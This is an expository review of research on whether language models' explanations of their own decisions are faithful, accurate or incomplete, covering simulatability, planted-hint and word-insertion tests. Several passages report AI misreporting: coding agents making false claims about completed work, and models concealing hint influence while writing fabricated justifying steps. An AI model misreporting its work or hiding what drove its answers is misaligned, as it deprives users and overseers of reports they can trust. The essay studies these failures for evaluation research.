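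NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes dataset and only 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 34% overall but −30% on the dilemmas, where its explanations made predictions worse. So a model can have a good average even if its explanations are uninformative about a particular kind of decision.

The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. With explanations, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. Calculated from these figures, the NSG is 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. The explanations were less informative for the stronger predictor, even accounting for its having less room to improve.

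The score also depends on what the predictor knows beforehand. In one variation, Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with both the explanation and the original answer to predictions made with neither. Qwen 3 0.6B, which has the lowest score on the standard measure, scored highest of the Qwen models on this one. It gives the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so seeing one of its answers helps a lot in predicting the others, even without the explanation.

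Part of the gain comes from reducing the predictors' bias toward expecting a change. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. An explanation could reduce this bias by revealing what affects the model's answer, or just by making the original answer sound well supported, so that a change seems less likely.

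### Highly misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors read it and then get the new case wrong. Among the ten models they list figures for, the rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. It was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The term "highly misleading" is stronger than its definition, which doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation. Suppose a model writes "I weighed the whole profile" and then gives a surprising answer to the edited case. All five predictors might get that case wrong with or without the explanation, and the definition would still count the explanation as highly misleading. The rates therefore include both empty explanations that failed to correct a bad guess and false ones that caused one. Counting the cases that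 all five predictors got right before reading the explanation and wrong afterwards would separate the two more cleanly.

The self-driving dilemma in which GPT-5.2 contradicted its own principle is a clearer case of a wrong commitment. In the full version, continuing straight would hit a concrete barrier and kill the people in the car, and the pedestrians were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 also wrote that an autonomous system should not intentionally strike pedestrians when an alternative exists, even if they are crossing illegally. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation, and both models changed their choice when the genders were swapped.

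Either explanation gives some information, because a reader would have good reason to expect the model to choose the barrier both times. The cause of the choices is less certain. Both models spared the women each time, which suggests that gender mattered, but each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part.

Concealed bias does not seem to explain most of the highly misleading cases. Mayne and colleagues compared how often these cases occurred when a given feature changed and when it stayed the same. In the income dataset, changes in race, sex or age barely affected the rate. In the breast cancer dataset, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the counterfactual patient differed in whether she had received radiation therapy. Degree of malignancy influenced the models' answers most, but changing it did not raise the rate. Mayne and colleagues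 conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use task-relevant features.

### Do explanations help people, and on other tasks?

The predictors in those experiments were all language models, and the decisions were yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions. An earlier paper by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. The study used seven types of follow-up question, with 100 of each. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, equivalent to an NSG of about 5%. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

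The volunteers had most trouble when the follow-up changed a condition. For example, one question asks whether the king of France visited Berlin, and its follow-up asks whether a president would do so if France had a president instead of a king. The volunteers got 36% of such questions right without explanations, which is worse than guessing, and 40% with them. One volunteer noted that GPT-4's explanation applied "if all conditions align", but the follow-up had changed the conditions, so it was unclear what GPT-4 would answer. This explanation was consistent with GPT-4's behaviour but did not cover the new case.

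Some volunteers got worse at predicting GPT-4's answers because of an explanation. One volunteer predicted an answer correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

Language models appeared to gain far more than people from the same kind of explanation. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor, GPT-3.5, and 15 for a stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the volunteers had to guess every time, while the language models could decline to answer, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error.

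The effect of this rule is visible in one test condition, where GPT-3.5 read GPT-4's chains of thought and GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-3.5 attempted | 57% | 91% |
| Accuracy on those it attempted | 84% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy, counting refusals as errors | 48% | 81% |

Most of the 33-point gain came from attempting more questions. If GPT-3.5 had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, the explanations would have raised its overall accuracy from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points. The extra attempts are still a benefit in Chen and colleagues' terms, because the explanations made more questions simulatable. But the 33-point gain isn't comparable with the volunteers' two-point gain or with the gains that Mayne and colleagues report.

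This study also found a bias opposite to the one in Mayne and colleagues' experiments. Without explanations, its predictors too often expected the model to keep its original answer, and explanations generally reduced this bias. This is some evidence against the idea that explanations help only by making the original answer sound firm. At least on these questions, explanations also helped predictors see when the answer would change.

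Hong and Roth then compared different kinds of explanation on a reading task. Three small models each read a Wikipedia passage and answered a question about it. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched that answer exactly. The explanations came either from the models themselves or from a tool that changes parts of a passage to find which parts most influence the answer.

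| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points, range over three models) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation by the model | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting of the tool's results | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word only | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent rewriting contained much the same evidence as the quoted sentence but helped far less, so fluency did not make up for a lack of detail. The large advantage of chains of thought is more surprising, because neither Chen and colleagues nor the study with volunteers had found a clear advantage over post-hoc explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' chains of thought helped predictors less than the explanations written for users did, perhaps because they were over five times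 as long.

Explanations have helped less on open-ended tasks. Karvonen and colleagues studied explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, such as the animation script whose outcome depended on parameter names. They used five predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. At first, explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped the weaker predictors. They made the stronger predictors less accurate because they included confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

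The training therefore seems to have replaced uninformative explanations with partly false ones. The effect on weaker predictors also shows that an explanation that is right only some of the time can improve the predictions of a reader who starts with poor guesses but mislead a reader who starts with better ones.

### When better predictions do not show faithfulness

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) argue in *ALMANACS*, a set of tests for explanation methods, that an explanation can be both faithful and complete only if it is simulatable. A reader who understood a correct explanation of everything that determines a model's behaviour could predict that behaviour. A failed prediction therefore suggests that the explanation is unfaithful or incomplete, but does not show which.

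An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers without containing any information about the model. Mills and colleagues imagine a method that "explains" a model's answers to calculus questions with short lessons on calculus. If the model usually answers correctly, the lessons will help. To prevent this, they used questions without an objective answer, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. They tested several methods, including self-explanations, on two small models of the time. Averaged over all topics, none of the methods helped GPT-4 predict the models' answers better than it could without explanations.

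Hong and Roth's reading task has a similar problem. Their prompt gave GPT-5-mini the questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quoted or described the passage therefore supplied facts that GPT-5-mini needed for the second question. In one case, GPT-5-mini had to predict how a model would answer a question about the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine. Without an explanation, it guessed 1890. With the model's chain of thought, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, but the helpful information there was mainly about the passage, namely that it mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine.

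Two further tests help show how much of the gain came from such facts. In the first, quoting a random sentence from the passage raised accuracy for Llama-3-8B by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence, so the choice of sentence mattered. In the second, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, with or without their explanations as extra training material. This imitator did see the passage. Training on the quoted sentences changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, as one would expect if they had helped mainly by supplying facts. Training on chains of thought still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 3.3 for Mistral-7B. The comparison is only suggestive, because learning from explanations differs from reading them.

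A more direct check is to replace a model's explanation with one written by a different model. If the prediction improves just as much, the improvement can't depend on information that only the original model could provide. Hong and Roth did this with chains of thought. Llama-3-8B's own reasoning raised the accuracy of predicting Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning raised it by 22.8 points.

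Mayne and colleagues made the same kind of swap under better conditions, because their predictors always saw the full description of each case. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the original question. They also excluded predictors from the explaining model's own family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
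|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, even though each model was explaining its own answer rather than that of the model in question. Most of the improvement therefore comes from information that another model can supply, such as which features usually matter in a diagnosis and in which direction.

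The self-explanations can still be faithful. Two models trained on similar text may rely on the same features, in which case one explanation can be true of both. If both heart-disease models depend on angina, "the absence of angina decided it" is correct whichever model wrote it. The result means only that most of the NSG can't be used as evidence that a model has reported something particular to itself.

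The remaining difference of 2 to 4 points is such evidence. It is small, but it appears in all five families, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero in each. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a sales employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, and Claude cited her low salary in an entry-level job, given her age and education. The new description gave her a few more years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay and Claude that she would leave, as their explanations had suggested. All five predictors were right about each model when they read that model's explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

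Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about itself that an outsider lacks. Some of the difference could come from the model reading its own chain of thought. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one before answering, also had an advantage, and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off had an advantage of 8.9 points over explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

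The results are also consistent with the model having no access to how it reached a particular answer. A model that associates short tenure with leaving will tend to use that association both when it predicts and when it explains, so its explanations would still match its decisions better than an outsider's. The other models also had not studied the behaviour of the model they were standing in for. One that had seen hundreds of its answers might have done as well as the model itself.

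## Accuracy: when a model explains a system other than itself

A model's explanation of an outside system, such as a training pipeline or a computer program, is accurate if what it says about the system is true, however the model came to say it. Faithfulness, on any reading, concerns the model that gives the explanation. GPT-4's remark about BLTs in Casablanca was correct about Morocco but misleading about GPT-4. A model can also be wrong about an outside system and still report its own reasons correctly.

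### An invented example: dropout

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, is trying to improve a neural network. The network's loss, a measure of its errors, is falling on the training data but rising on the validation data, which is kept out of training. This is a sign that the network is memorising its training examples (overfitting). The agent adds dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. In the same edit, it halves the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The validation loss falls from 0.52 to 0.46, and the agent writes: "The network was overfitting, so I added dropout. This lowered the validation loss."

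Anyone who believes this will expect the loss to go back up without dropout. An engineer removes the dropout, keeps the new learning rate, and gets a loss of 0.46 again. The engineer then tries dropout with the old learning rate.

| Validation loss | Old learning rate | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| With dropout | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The learning rate produced the whole improvement, so the claim that dropout lowered the loss is inaccurate. But the agent may really have added dropout because it saw signs of overfitting. The engineer can't test that by rerunning the pipeline, and would have to show the agent different inputs, such as loss curves with no sign of overfitting. If the agent still adds dropout, its stated reason becomes doubtful.

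The failed prediction therefore shows that the agent is wrong about the pipeline. Calling the explanation unfaithful on that evidence alone would be a mistake, and would suggest training the agent to report its reasons more honestly. That training would not help this agent, which needs to change one thing at a time.

An agent could also explain the pipeline accurately but give an unfaithful account of how it reached that explanation. For example, it might correctly attribute a metric change to the learning rate and say it worked this out from the loss curves, when it had copied the conclusion from a comment in the code.

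The engineer needs the run with dropout and the old learning rate to rule out the problem in the credit example, where either of two factors was enough to trigger a penalty. If that run had also given 0.46, dropout could lower the loss after all.

### Crediting the wrong component

*AgentX* (2026) describes a similar case in a real system, where agents do research on the recommendation models of Kuaishou, a video app. Before each training run, an agent has to state how its change is supposed to work and what should appear in the logs if it does. In one run, the agent added a gate, a component that multiplies signals in the network by a learned factor. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, rose by 0.0003. But according to the logs, the gate's activation had stayed near zero throughout training, so the gate could not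 have worked as described. The system marked the cause as unclear and did not record the gain. After a one-line fix to the gate, AUC rose by 0.0022 and everything the agent had predicted appeared in the logs.

A check like this is good at catching a mechanism that never operated, but it gives weaker evidence that an active mechanism caused the gain, because something else in the same edit could have raised the score. In the dropout example, the logs would show dropout switching off parts of the network as intended.

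Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, list this error among the ways that automated research goes wrong, describing it as crediting a system's overall improvement to a component that nobody tested separately. They audited four automated research systems, including their own. Their counts add up to 308 claims about what experiments had shown. Seven did not match the records, and the auditors could not verify another 59 within a fixed budget. These 59 belong in a separate category because an unverifiable claim may well be true.

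The term "unfaithful" causes some confusion here. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as unfaithful if it makes a false or unsupported claim about what the agent did or achieved. The study found at least one such claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent edited the code and wrote that the edit ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

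That report was inaccurate by the definitions used here, but the agent may well have made the edit for the reason it gave. The 37% is therefore a rate of false or unsupported claims about the work and doesn't show how often agents misreport their reasons.

Researchers can measure accuracy without looking at a model's reasons. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) used benchmarks with a published result for every possible configuration. Models made claims of the form "this edit helps more when that other setting has this value", and the researchers checked each claim against the published results. On a benchmark of small image classifiers, 79% of Claude Sonnet's claims were true, compared with 11% of all possible claims.

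Accuracy rose to 83% when Sonnet drafted 30 claims and then chose ten. The researchers told it to keep claims that it considered at least 55% likely but that other models would doubt. When they asked Sonnet separately how likely the claims were, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the chosen claims, compared with 45% of the rejected ones. If Sonnet had cited the instructions to explain its choices, we would have good reason to doubt that explanation, even though most of the chosen claims were true.

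### Forecasting the results of machine-learning experiments

An explanation of a planned change usually implies a forecast. For example, an agent that says dropout will help because the network is overfitting implies that the loss will fall. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such forecasts are.

The researchers took eight tasks from past machine-learning competitions and had three models propose changes to a working solution. Half of the requests were for ideas that would improve the score, and half were for plausible ideas that would make it worse. The models implemented their ideas, and the researchers recorded the new scores. Five models then predicted each new score from the task description, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the edit to the code. The researchers analysed 269 of the 288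 ideas.

Scores on different tasks aren't comparable, so the researchers divided each change by σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on that task. They then fitted a straight line to the predicted changes as a function of the real ones. R² measures how closely the predictions follow the line, from 0 to 1. The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the real change is 1σ larger.

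| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Even the best model's forecasts had an average R² of only about 0.5, and accuracy varied widely between tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. Each idea was run only once, so some of the apparent error may be random variation in training.

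All the slopes are below 1. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. But a reader who wants to estimate the result from the forecast needs to regress the actual change on the predicted change. The slope of that line, R² divided by the original slope, is 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the others, so the forecasts slightly overstate the differences between ideas. If Opus 5.5 predicts 1σ more for one idea than for another, the real difference will average about 0.8σ.

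Both descriptions are correct. The model's forecasts fall short of the largest real changes because those changes have causes it didn't predict. Its most extreme forecasts overshoot because they include some of its errors. A slope below 1 is therefore normal for any forecaster with incomplete information, and it doesn't mean readers should scale the forecasts up.

The models in this study gave a one-line reason with each forecast, but the researchers scored only the forecasts. The results still matter for any explanation that implies a forecast. The best model forecast the wrong direction 18% of the time, and the worst did so 31% of the time. If a model's explanations agree with its forecasts, they will imply the wrong direction about as often. Many of the forecast errors were on changes too small to matter, and every model did better when the researchers excluded those changes.

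One of the larger errors came from the dog-breed task. Asked for an idea that would hurt the score, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would get worse by 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ. Any explanation of why the stronger penalty would hurt the score would have been inaccurate, even if it faithfully reported Opus 5.5's reasons.

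Correctly predicting the direction of a metric change doesn't confirm an explanation either. The agent in the dropout example would have predicted correctly that its edit would lower the loss. Only the run without dropout shows that it credited the wrong part of the edit.

A model makes some errors because it doesn't know enough about the system. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of experiments in five research settings, with and without records of earlier experiments in the same setting. With the records, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the experiments rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The model was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from what it knew about the outside system.

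Another test used records from other settings. For one small language model, these records improved the forecasts' ranking of the experiments, raising the correlation from 0.72 to 0.78. But they also increased the average error in predicted effect size by about 8%.

### Calibration and discrimination

For probability forecasts, the standard names for these two qualities are calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, events given an 80% probability should happen 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out better.

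A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts forecasts into $B$ groups by stated probability and compares each group's average forecast with what happened:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in group $b$, $n$ is the total number, $\bar p_b$ is the group's average stated probability, and $\bar y_b$ is the fraction of its cases that succeeded. A value of zero is perfect.

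Suppose a model proposes 200 words in a guessing game. It gives 100 of them a 90% chance of success, and 20 succeed. It gives the other 100 a 60% chance, and 5 succeed. The forecasts exceed the actual success rates by 70 and 55 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.625, which is very poor. But the words the model rated more likely succeeded four times as often, so its forecasts are still useful for choosing which words to try. A reader who knows this record can also correct the forecasts by treating "90%" as 20%.

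Another model might give all 200 words a 12.5% chance, the overall success rate. Its ECE would be zero, but its forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose between words. They resemble "I weighed the whole profile" in the heart-disease example in that respect.

*Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) found high ECE together with useful rankings in Contexto, a game in which the player looks for a hidden word and each guess is ranked by its similarity to that word. Three language models played it through evolutionary search, which keeps the best guesses so far and prompts the model for variations on them. With each set of three words, the model also gave a short rationale and its probability of reaching the 100 closest words. In one game, with the hidden word "fever", a model gave a probability of 80%, but its best word ranked 5,053rd.

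| Model | Average stated chance | Observed success | ECE | Correlation of confidence with rank | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 0.363 | −0.230 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.652 | −0.450 | 0.717 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 0.594 | −0.211 | 0.625 |

The last three columns are medians over games. A more negative correlation is better, because lower ranks are closer to the target. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

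All three models were far too confident. Gemma's probabilities were the worst calibrated, but they had the best discrimination, which made them the most useful for choosing between guesses.

The comparison probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The prompt asked for the chance that the *best* proposed word would reach the top 100, but the researchers scored the first word that the game graded. If all three words had the same chance as the first, the chance that at least one would succeed would be at most three times as high, or 30% for Qwen, 37% for Gemma and 22% for Ministral. Even these upper limits are well below the stated probabilities, so the models were still overconfident under this generous assumption.

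### Accuracy, influence and faithfulness in the same experiment

The probabilities show only how accurate the models' forecasts were. Pan and colleagues tested the rationales separately. When the search prompts a model for a variation on an earlier guess, the prompt includes the rationale for that guess. They replayed 754 of these prompts with the original rationale, an unrelated one, filler text of the same length, or nothing in its place.

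The original rationale did not detectably help, and the test rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Guesses made with the rationale ranked an estimated 50 places worse than guesses made without one, with a 95% interval from no difference to 279 places worse. Compared with filler, the estimated difference was zero, and the interval included a benefit of up to 242 places. A benefit of that size is small on a scale that runs to tens of thousands, but it could matter for a guess already close to the target.

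This result concerns how an old rationale influences later guesses, so it resembles a test of dependence. It doesn't show whether the rationale was a faithful account of the guess it came with. Each rationale was post-hoc, but it could still correctly describe what led to the guess. The models also listed the earlier words they said they had relied on. A more direct test of faithfulness would remove those words from the prompt and check whether the guess changed.

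Pan and colleagues also compared the most successful guesses, which the search kept, with similar ones that it discarded, and found no detectable difference in how accurate their probabilities were. A research agent that keeps any change that raises the score could likewise collect good changes with bad explanations.

A sensible rationale doesn't guarantee a good proposal. In *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?*, Salem (2026) had a language model choose which parts of an image detector a search program should adjust. The model gave readable reasons for its choices, but the results were not detectably better than those from random choices. Each comparison had only three to five pairs of runs, so Salem could have missed a small advantage.

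### Checking the steps in between

An overall score can improve for many reasons, so it helps to check something more specific that the explanation implies. *OPTIMAS* (Zaeed, Islam and Indic, 2026) does this for programs that run on graphics processors. Its system, Optimas, measures where a program loses time, then asks a language model to rewrite the code and cite the measurement behind each edit. It then measures the program again.

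One of its checks, Directional Consistency, is the share of edited programs in which the measurements move the way the diagnosis implies. If the diagnosis is that the processor waits too long for memory, the counters for memory-related waiting should fall after the edit. A program that got faster while those counters stayed the same would fail the check, because something else would have caused the speed-up.

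In Zaeed and colleagues' worked example, measurements showed that a program was often waiting for memory. GPT-5 added a keyword that tells the compiler two blocks of data don't overlap, so the compiler could safely reorder memory accesses. On one line of code, the count of the main type of waiting fell from 45,387 to 22,642. The number of thread groups ready to run in each cycle rose from 0.16 to 0.40, and the processor issued an instruction every 3.5 cycles instead of every 6.4.

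These results support the diagnosis, some more strongly than others. A count of waiting tends to fall whenever a program runs faster, whatever the cause. The per-cycle figures are stronger evidence because they don't fall automatically with running time. The check also covers only the direction of a change, so an explanation that predicted a huge reduction in waiting would pass even if the actual reduction were tiny.

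Attribution is fairly easy in this example because GPT-5 made only one kind of edit. In another program, it stopped recomputing a value, restructured a loop and changed how the program read some of its data. If waiting fell after all three edits, the program would pass the check, but an explanation that credited only the loop change could still be wrong. As with dropout, an engineer would have to undo each edit separately to see whether it reduced waiting.

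## Omission: whether leaving out a cause makes an explanation unfaithful

A model's explanation of its answer can name a real cause and leave out another that mattered just as much or more. In the heart-disease example, the model correctly wrote that the normal ECG counted against disease, but it didn't mention angina, and adding angina reversed the answer. Some researchers call such an explanation unfaithful and others call it incomplete. Much of the published evidence about unfaithful explanations depends on this choice, because two common tests add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

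### Planted hints

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether its explanation mentions the clue. Turpin and colleagues popularized this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct option was always in the same position in the examples before the question. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position but never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers.

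*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought, using six kinds of hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models. The rates below cover only cases in which a hint changed the answer.

| Model | Tested in | Influential hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 25% |
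| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 2026 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 2026 | 89.9% |

The two studies used different judges to decide what counts as an acknowledgement, so their rates aren't directly comparable. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases from the 12 models and got different rates. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases, and keywords combined with a panel of language models found them in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet, which counted a mention only if the hint played a real part in the reasoning, found them in 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the panel and Claude Sonnet differed by 30.6 percentage points.

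How often researchers find omissions also depends on which text they read. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The gap could also arise because final answers are usually short summaries. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

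A low acknowledgement rate doesn't show what the models wrote instead. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model produced several steps ending in 4, including a made-up step that turned 0.8 into 4 via the fraction 4/5. An analysis of the model's internals indicated that these steps had little effect on the answer. That explanation is false and also omits the hint. Another model might give a valid argument for the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and the test would count this as the same failure.

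### Inserted words

The second test, from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023), uses ordinary words instead of hints. A program inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input. If the model's answer changes, its explanation for the new answer should contain the inserted word.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. It had to decide whether the sentence implied that the man was outdoors ("entailment"), ruled it out ("contradiction") or left it open ("neutral"). The model gave neutral a probability of 99.8%, explaining that the man could be sweeping inside a building. When "building" was changed to "grayish building", the model gave entailment a probability of 93.8%. Its new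 explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, did not mention "grayish".

The man was sweeping the ground in both versions, so that fact alone can't explain why the answer changed. Someone who read only the second explanation would wrongly expect the model to say "entailment" even without the word "grayish". But the model answered each version in a fresh context, so when it generated each explanation, nothing in its input showed that a small change in wording would change the answer.

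The test's score is the fraction of influential words that the explanations mention. For insertion $i$, let $I_i$ be 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise, and let $E_i$ be 1 if the new explanation contains the word and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i E_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i}$$

Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can get a perfect score by copying its whole input as the explanation, because the copy always contains the inserted word. In the heart-disease example, an explanation that repeated the man's whole record would include angina whenever it was present, but the doctor would learn no more from it than from "I weighed the whole profile".

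Real explanations can come close to this. The 2024 paper tested Llama-2-70B on judging whether one sentence implies another, answering common-sense questions with five options, and finding which of two sentences defies common sense.

| Task | Influential words not mentioned | Correlation between influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Five-option questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
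| Defying common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for the five-option questions look best in the first column and worst in the second. They mentioned most of the influential words because they repeated much of the question, including words that had no influence.

The last column is the paper's own measure, the Correlational Counterfactual Test. It replaces the yes-or-no value $I_i$ with the total shift in the model's probabilities,

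$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each answer before and after the insertion. For "grayish", the shift is 0.94 out of a possible 1. The score is the correlation between these shifts and the mentions $E_i$. It is positive only if explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

The 2025 paper by Siegel and colleagues simplifies this by going back to the yes-or-no $I_i$ and correlating it with $E_i$. The simpler version predicts most of the variation in the original and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Here is an invented example with 100 insertions, 20 of which change the answer:

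| Style of explanation | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Simple score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 0.66 |
| Wordy | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Terse | 8 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 40% | 0.59 |

The wordy explanations do best on the simple score, but they mention 95% of all inserted words, whether or not the words were influential. The terse explanations omit most of the influential words, but every word they mention was influential. A test that penalises only omissions would rank the terse explanations last.

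The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how many insertions change the answer. With the same habits, the selective model would have a correlation of 0.70 if half of the insertions were influential, but 0.45 if only 5% were. To avoid this, the 2025 paper also asks each model for both concise and comprehensive explanations and measures how well mentions separate influential words from the rest across these styles. A score of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about which words were influential. The paper tested 75 models, and the larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful on all its measures.

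These tests check only whether the word appears in the explanation, however it is used. An explanation stating that "grayish" makes no difference would count as mentioning it, but one that referred to "the building's colour" would not.

### What an explanation states and what it implies

An omission can mislead because of what people expect from an answer to "why?". In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation normally assume that the others are following certain maxims. The maxim of quality is to say only what one believes to be true and has evidence for. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.

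In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and says only that the student's English is excellent and attendance has been regular. Both statements may be true, but the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, since a teacher who thought otherwise would have said so. Grice called this kind of unstated message an implicature.

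In the heart-disease example, the false explanation "his age decided it" breaks the maxim of quality. "The normal ECG counted against disease" satisfies that maxim, but if the doctor asked for the main reasons, it breaks the maxim of quantity and implies that no more important reason was left out. On this view, an explanation can misrepresent a decision by what it implies, even if every statement in it is true.

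*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness et al., 2025) bases its measure of faithfulness on the view that explanations "imply by omission" that the unmentioned parts of a question had no influence. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

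To measure this more generally, Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or test results, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. A concept's causal effect is how much the tested model's distribution of answers changes as a result. Its explanation-implied effect is how often the tested model's explanations present it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two scores across concepts.

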